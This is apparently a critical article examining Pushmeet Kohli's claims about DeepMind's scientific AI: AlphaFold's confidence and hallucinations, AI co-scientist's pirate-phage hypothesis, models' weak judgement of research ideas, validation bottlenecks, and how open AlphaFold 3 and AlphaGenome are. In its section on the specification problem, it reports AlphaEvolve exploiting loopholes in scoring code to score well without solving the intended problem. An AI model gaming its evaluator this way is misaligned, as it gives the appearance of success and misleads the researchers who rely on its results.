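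Disordered proteins, which have stretches with no fixed shape, are a harder case. AlphaFold 2 usually shows such a stretch as a loose ribbon with a low confidence score. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. It builds structures with a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, which can produce an ordered structure where none exists. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), who developed AlphaFold 3, reported this problem and reduced it by training the model on AlphaFold 2's ribbons.

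When Iannaccone asked about these hallucinations, Kohli pointed to the confidence scores and to five years of laboratory tests by scientists. But much of that testing was of AlphaFold 2, since AlphaFold 3 came out only in 2024.

Kohli said in July 2025 that current LLMs "don't have calibrated uncertainty", meaning their stated confidence doesn't match how often they are right. This was too sweeping. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before it was trained to be a helpful assistant, but much less closely afterwards. His claim was better supported for the finished assistants that scientists use.

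It is unclear whether his remark still holds for research. Testing calibration takes many predictions with known outcomes. Exam questions provide these easily, but a new hypothesis in biology may take years to test. An LLM's confidence in such a hypothesis therefore lacks a track record comparable to AlphaFold's, even if the same model is well calibrated on exams.

### AI co-scientist and the Imperial College result

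AI co-scientist works on questions that have neither an exact evaluator nor a tested confidence score. Some copies of Gemini propose hypotheses and others judge them. Kohli said the system's first answer may be little better than Gemini's alone, but that the answers improve greatly if the system runs for days. He suggested that there are good ideas among Gemini's less likely outputs, and that Gemini is much better at recognising them than at producing them. He compared this to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

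His main example comes from Imperial College London, where researchers study "pirate phages", pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria with the help of viruses. Pirate phages can make their own protein shell, but they need a virus's tail to get into a cell. The Imperial team had found that the phages take tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different species of bacteria. It hadn't yet published this when it put the question to AI co-scientist. Kohli told Iannaccone that the system read decades of research and "independently" arrived at a hypothesis matching the one the team had spent years developing and testing.

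The system had a lot of help. Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* in 2025 that the material given to it included the team's own 2023 paper, which described how these elements steal tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought this happened only inside a cell the virus had infected, but they later found that the elements could also pick up tails outside the cell. José Penadés, who led the research at Imperial, replied that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

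"Independently" is fair if it means the system hadn't seen the answer, but it had seen most of the clues. Connecting them was still useful, since the team had taken a long time to do so. The popular comparison of two days with ten years, which Lubroth put to Kohli, is misleading because the ten years included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true. The case is also a single success on a question whose answer the researchers already knew, so it doesn't show how often the system's other hypotheses would hold up when tested.

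In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models judge research ideas. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

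This weakens Kohli's comparison with problems whose answers are easy to check. It doesn't refute his claim that models judge ideas better than they produce them, which can be true even if they judge them poorly. AI safety proposals may also be harder to compare than hypotheses in biology. A judge that is right 60% of the time can still produce a good ranking over many comparisons if its mistakes are random. But if copies of one model share blind spots, extra rounds of debate will repeat the mistakes.

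### The specification problem

A good evaluator can still reward the wrong thing. Kohli writes in his essay that as agents become more powerful, scientists must describe problems extremely precisely, because otherwise the agents tend to find solutions that break the scientists' unstated assumptions. He calls this the specification problem.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study by a team that included the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, explains that AlphaEvolve's users typically write the evaluator, the code that scores its answers. Tao wrote on his blog that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding loopholes in this code. For example, if the scoring was too forgiving of approximate answers, AlphaEvolve would find answers that scored well without solving the intended problem.

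Some requirements are also hard to express in code. For example, Kohli said that a mathematician choosing among several algorithms that perform equally well would prefer the most elegant. He said people could score them, but not at the scale AlphaEvolve needs. The system can use an LLM to grade simplicity instead, but this brings back the problem of relying on a model's judgement.

In Kohli's view, people decide the "what", meaning which problem to solve and what counts as success, while AI takes over more and more of the "how". The AlphaEvolve paper illustrates the system with the same two words.

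In practice, the "what" and the "how" are harder to separate. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints in their own problems. They often learned what they wanted only after seeing what the system produced. Kohli also predicts in his own essay that AI will surface important questions "before anyone thinks to ask them". That would give AI a part in choosing problems, though people could still decide which of its questions to pursue.

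### Validation as a bottleneck

Kohli told Sequoia's hosts that the need for real-world tests depends on how much one trusts the evaluator. A good score from a computer model is enough only if the model describes reality perfectly; otherwise, somebody has to test the result. He named validation and making the tools accessible as the two main bottlenecks for AI in science.

Kohli's example is drug development. Researchers first have to identify a protein involved in a disease, then find a molecule that binds to it. He said understanding the protein's structure and interactions sometimes took two years, and that AlphaFold has helped cut this to weeks or months. The drug must still go through toxicity tests and three phases of clinical trials. If a drug takes twelve years to develop and AlphaFold saves two, development still takes ten years, however accurate AlphaFold's predictions are.

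He hopes newer biology models will shorten some of the later stages. He told Lubroth that Google DeepMind also has a laboratory for biological experiments and is building an automated one for materials. The laboratories are mainly for validation, but if experiments become efficient enough, the results could also be used in training, so that a model learns from its wrong predictions.

A survey co-authored by his employer supports him on the bottleneck. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck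 moves to later ones such as testing.

These are scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow because ideas have become easier to generate, even if laboratories test as many as before. Either way, someone has to choose which hypotheses to test first. If scientists leave that choice to a model, the poor scores on *TASTE* suggest that good ideas could be tested after weaker ones.

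## How open are the tools he describes as available to everyone?

Kohli told Sequoia Capital's hosts that AlphaFold 2 advanced, sped up and "democratized" structural biology. He gave the example of a scientist in Latin America, South Asia or Africa who studies a neglected tropical disease. That scientist used to have no chance of finding the structure of a parasite's protein, because they lacked money and instruments such as a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Now they can look up the structure and start thinking about drugs.

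Kohli's claim that the tools are available to everyone is largely right for protein structures. The European Bioinformatics Institute hosts the free AlphaFold database and keeps it up to date. Its *AlphaFold Database release notes* give the latest total as 241 million structures, which users can view one by one, request through an API or download in bulk.

When Kohli calls accessibility a main bottleneck, he seems to mean ease of use, since he explained that a sophisticated technology won't have the desired impact "if people don't know how to use it". In *How artificial intelligence can transform the UK’s leadership of scientific discovery*, a PoliticsHome opinion article for British politicians, he argued that AI literacy should be as basic to a scientist's education as statistics or microscopy. But a tool can be easy to use and still be closed. For example, a website may need no training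 while its owner decides what visitors may ask and how often.

### Five kinds of access

People call a scientific AI system "open" when its owner provides any of five things:

- Free data are predictions that the owner has already made. A scientist needs no computing power to use them, but can't get an answer for a case the owner hasn't run.
- A free web tool makes new predictions. It suits a biologist with a handful of proteins to study.
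- An API lets a scientist's own software send queries, which makes large studies practical if the owner allows enough of them. The owner can still change or withdraw the model.
- Published code lets others see how the method works and look for mistakes. Without the weights, they would have to train the model again to run it.
- Downloadable weights, together with the code, let a scientist reproduce published results, study the model's failures and adapt it to new tasks, as far as the licence permits.

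DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code, weights and predictions. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to *Nature* by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, credits this openness with enabling new methods for designing proteins and predicting how they assemble.

Some research needs even more than a model's weights. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University built OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other scientists can train themselves. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, researchers used it to test how well the method handles unfamiliar shapes. They trained it only on alpha helices, which are coils, and found that it could still predict the rough geometry of beta sheets, which are flatter. Researchers couldn't run this experiment through a website, because they need to control the training data.

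### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

*Nature* published AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 without its code. DeepMind had developed the model with Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis founded to build on AlphaFold. Outsiders could use it only through a website, AlphaFold Server, for non-commercial work and at most ten predictions a day. The website also offered only a fixed list of common small molecules, so a scientist like the one Kohli imagines, who could look up a parasite's protein, couldn't test how a new drug candidate would bind to it.

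Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist at Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He asked repeatedly for the code and didn't get it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and according to GEN they didn't let him review the revised version. He and nine others then wrote the open letter, which gathered more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May. They objected that:

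- reviewers and readers couldn't verify the paper's claims
- the daily limit ruled out large studies
- the published pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, would take months to turn into a working program

Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that DeepMind had gained the prestige of a peer-reviewed paper without letting anyone reproduce the results, and that *Nature* had allowed this. The journal's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that its policy allowed exceptions, and that the journal considers factors including biosecurity when making decisions about code.

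Kohli responded on X on 13 May. He doubled the website's limit to 20 predictions a day and wrote that his team was "working on releasing the AF3 model (incl weights) for academic use", adding "within 6 months". Goddard (2024), a developer of the molecular graphics program ChimeraX, quoted the post in full on a mailing list. Earlier that day, Goddard had told users that a contact at DeepMind knew of no plans to release the code. When Kohli posted, the letter was already circulating online and had more than 500 signatures. This timing suggests that the protest changed DeepMind's plans, or at least led it to announce them sooner.

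*Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, welcomed the post but pointed out that its promise was not binding. Kohli's team kept the promise with two days to spare. Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) records the release of code and weights for academic use on 11 November.

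Anyone could download AlphaFold 3's code under a Creative Commons licence, but had to ask Google for the weights, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3*. Only people at non-commercial organisations are eligible for the weights, according to Google DeepMind's application form. They may not share the weights outside their organisation, or use the predictions in connection with commercial work or to train a similar model. Every copy of the weights contains an identifier unique to the application, and Google keeps records of downloads to monitor compliance.

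Google has since relaxed the terms for the *AlphaFold 3* code. Its repository now lists the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use it too. But the code covers only inference (running a trained model), and Google DeepMind still provides the weights at its "sole discretion". A laboratory that gets the weights also needs a graphics processor, which the website's users don't.

By February 2026, other groups had built several versions that came close to matching AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. One of them, the open-source Boltz-2 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can also predict how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein. When DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team, CASP's cofounder John Moult told Scientific American that he doubted it would do much harm,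 "because other people are now doing it, too". Scientists got open tools of this kind partly because other groups rebuilt what DeepMind had withheld.

### AlphaGenome and the newer agents

AlphaGenome, the DNA model, has had a more gradual release. Scientists got an API in June 2025, and the *Nature* paper followed in January 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) puts the code under Apache 2.0 and allows only non-commercial organisations to use the weights. Unlike AlphaFold 3's, these terms let a university share the weights with other non-commercial organisations. They also exclude residents of embargoed countries, so a geneticist in Iran, for instance, can't legally use the model.

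In *AlphaGenome Atlas* (September 2026), Kohli and Avsec announced a database modelled on AlphaFold's. The human genome has about three billion letters, and each could change into any of three others. The Atlas covers all nine billion possible changes. It gives each one a single score for its likely impact, so a doctor's research team with thousands of suspicious variants can decide which to study first. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), researchers at the Broad Institute used the score to find a variant that earlier work had overlooked, in a gene linked to severe epilepsy. Laboratory tests confirmed the predicted effect.

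The Atlas is free for non-commercial use, and Google promised commercial access through Google Cloud "soon". Companies can already use the original AlphaGenome there. In November, *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that predicts how variants affect particular types of human cell.

| System | What outsiders can use | First available | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
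| AlphaFold database | Data, website, API | 2021 | Free, including for companies |
| AlphaFold 2 | Code and weights | 2021 | Free, including for companies |
| AlphaFold 3 website | Web tool | May 2024 | Non-commercial; daily limit; restricted list of small molecules |
| AlphaFold 3 model | Code and weights | November 2024 | Weights by application, for non-commercial organisations only |
| AlphaGenome | API, code and weights | API in June 2025 | Free for non-commercial use; companies go through Google Cloud |
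| AlphaGenome Atlas | Data, website, API | September 2026 | Free for non-commercial use; Google Cloud access announced for companies |
| AlphaEvolve | Published paper and results; access to the system through Google | May 2025 | At first for selected users, with no public code |
| AI co-scientist | Published paper; access to the system through Google | February 2025 | At first for research organisations that Google accepted as testers |

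The general agents are harder to open up than the specialised models. AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist both run on Gemini, whose weights Google has not released. Other researchers can write a similar harness around another LLM, but they can't run the original systems on their own computers. This matters more for AI co-scientist than for AlphaEvolve, whose mathematical results outsiders can check. To learn how often AI co-scientist's hypotheses are good, outsiders need to try it on many questions, and they can do that only on Google's terms.

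### Biosecurity and business

Kohli gave a commercial reason for restricting AlphaFold 3. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that he told *Nature* DeepMind had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The terms fit that reason, since the website left out the drug-like molecules that Isomorphic's business depends on, and the weights are off limits to companies that might compete with it.

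His 2026 essay leaves out both this reason and the dispute. In it, Kohli writes that AlphaFold Server followed "extensive risk assessments" and consultation with more than fifty experts in biosecurity, research and industry. According to GEN, John Jumper told reporters in 2024 that the consultation had found that AlphaFold 3's benefits to science far outweighed the small additional risk. That finding supports making the model available, but it doesn't settle whether to offer a website or release the weights.

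There is a reasonable biosecurity case for offering the tool through a website, because the owner can watch for suspicious requests and block users, whereas nobody can recall weights once they have spread. The application form gives Google some of the same control, since Google checks who is applying and can trace a leaked copy. But the conditions on the form mostly separate commercial users from everyone else. If biosecurity had been the main concern, Google would probably have asked applicants what they plan to study and whether their laboratories have safeguards. The open alternatives have also weakened the biosecurity case, because someone Google refuses can use another model.

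Google is under commercial pressure to limit what it gives away. According to Scientific American, Hassabis's decision to release AlphaFold for free caused friction inside the company because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Isomorphic has drug-development deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds. Google Cloud, where Kohli is Chief Scientist, benefits when companies come to it for models that universities get free. This income can also pay for the free versions, and a company that earned nothing from its discoveries might stop publishing them.

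Isomorphic has gone further and kept its latest system private. In February 2026 it described IsoDDE, a set of models for designing drugs, in a 27-page report that included little about how they work. Isomorphic reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins bind to small molecules. AlQuraishi called it an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" but said that outsiders "know nothing of the details". Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, thinks open groups can catch up using public data. Until they do, only Isomorphic has the best tool for the drug-design work that Kohli wants his neglected-disease scientist to take up.

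### Who uses the tools?

The best evidence for democratisation is the AlphaFold database's reach. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), which Kohli co-wrote, reports that the database has more than 3 million users among researchers in over 190 countries, including more than 1 million in low- and middle-income countries. Two Turkish undergraduates, Alper and Taner Karagöl, got into structural biology without an expensive laboratory. The article describes how they taught themselves from online AlphaFold tutorials and went on to publish 15 papers.

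A million users is a lot, but they come from a very broad category of countries. Under the World Bank's definition at the time, middle-income countries included China, India and Brazil, which have many well-equipped laboratories. The article doesn't give totals for individual countries, so the figure doesn't show how many users work in places where scientists lack instruments.

Kohli writes in PoliticsHome that AlphaFold has more than 170,000 users in Britain, or about one for every 400 people. Across low- and middle-income countries, the figure is roughly one for every 6,000 to 7,000. Much of this gap must come from differences in how many biologists each country employs, which a free database can't change. A fairer test would compare the share of biologists in each country who use AlphaFold, and what they do with it.

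Access to predictions may also help well-funded laboratories more than others. Hassabis and colleagues cite an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental protein structures, which only people with access to the necessary instruments can produce. Similarly, the institutions that Google DeepMind thanks for collaborating on AlphaGenome Atlas are all in the United States or Britain, though the atlas's free website may draw a wider group.

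AlphaFold 3's website has reached far fewer people than the database. By November 2025 it had made more than 8 million predictions, but only for "thousands" of researchers. Some of that gap is expected, since many biologists only need to look up a known protein, and others run AlphaFold 3 on their own computers. Still, the millions of users Kohli cites are mostly evidence of how many people used the predictions DeepMind gave away without restrictions.
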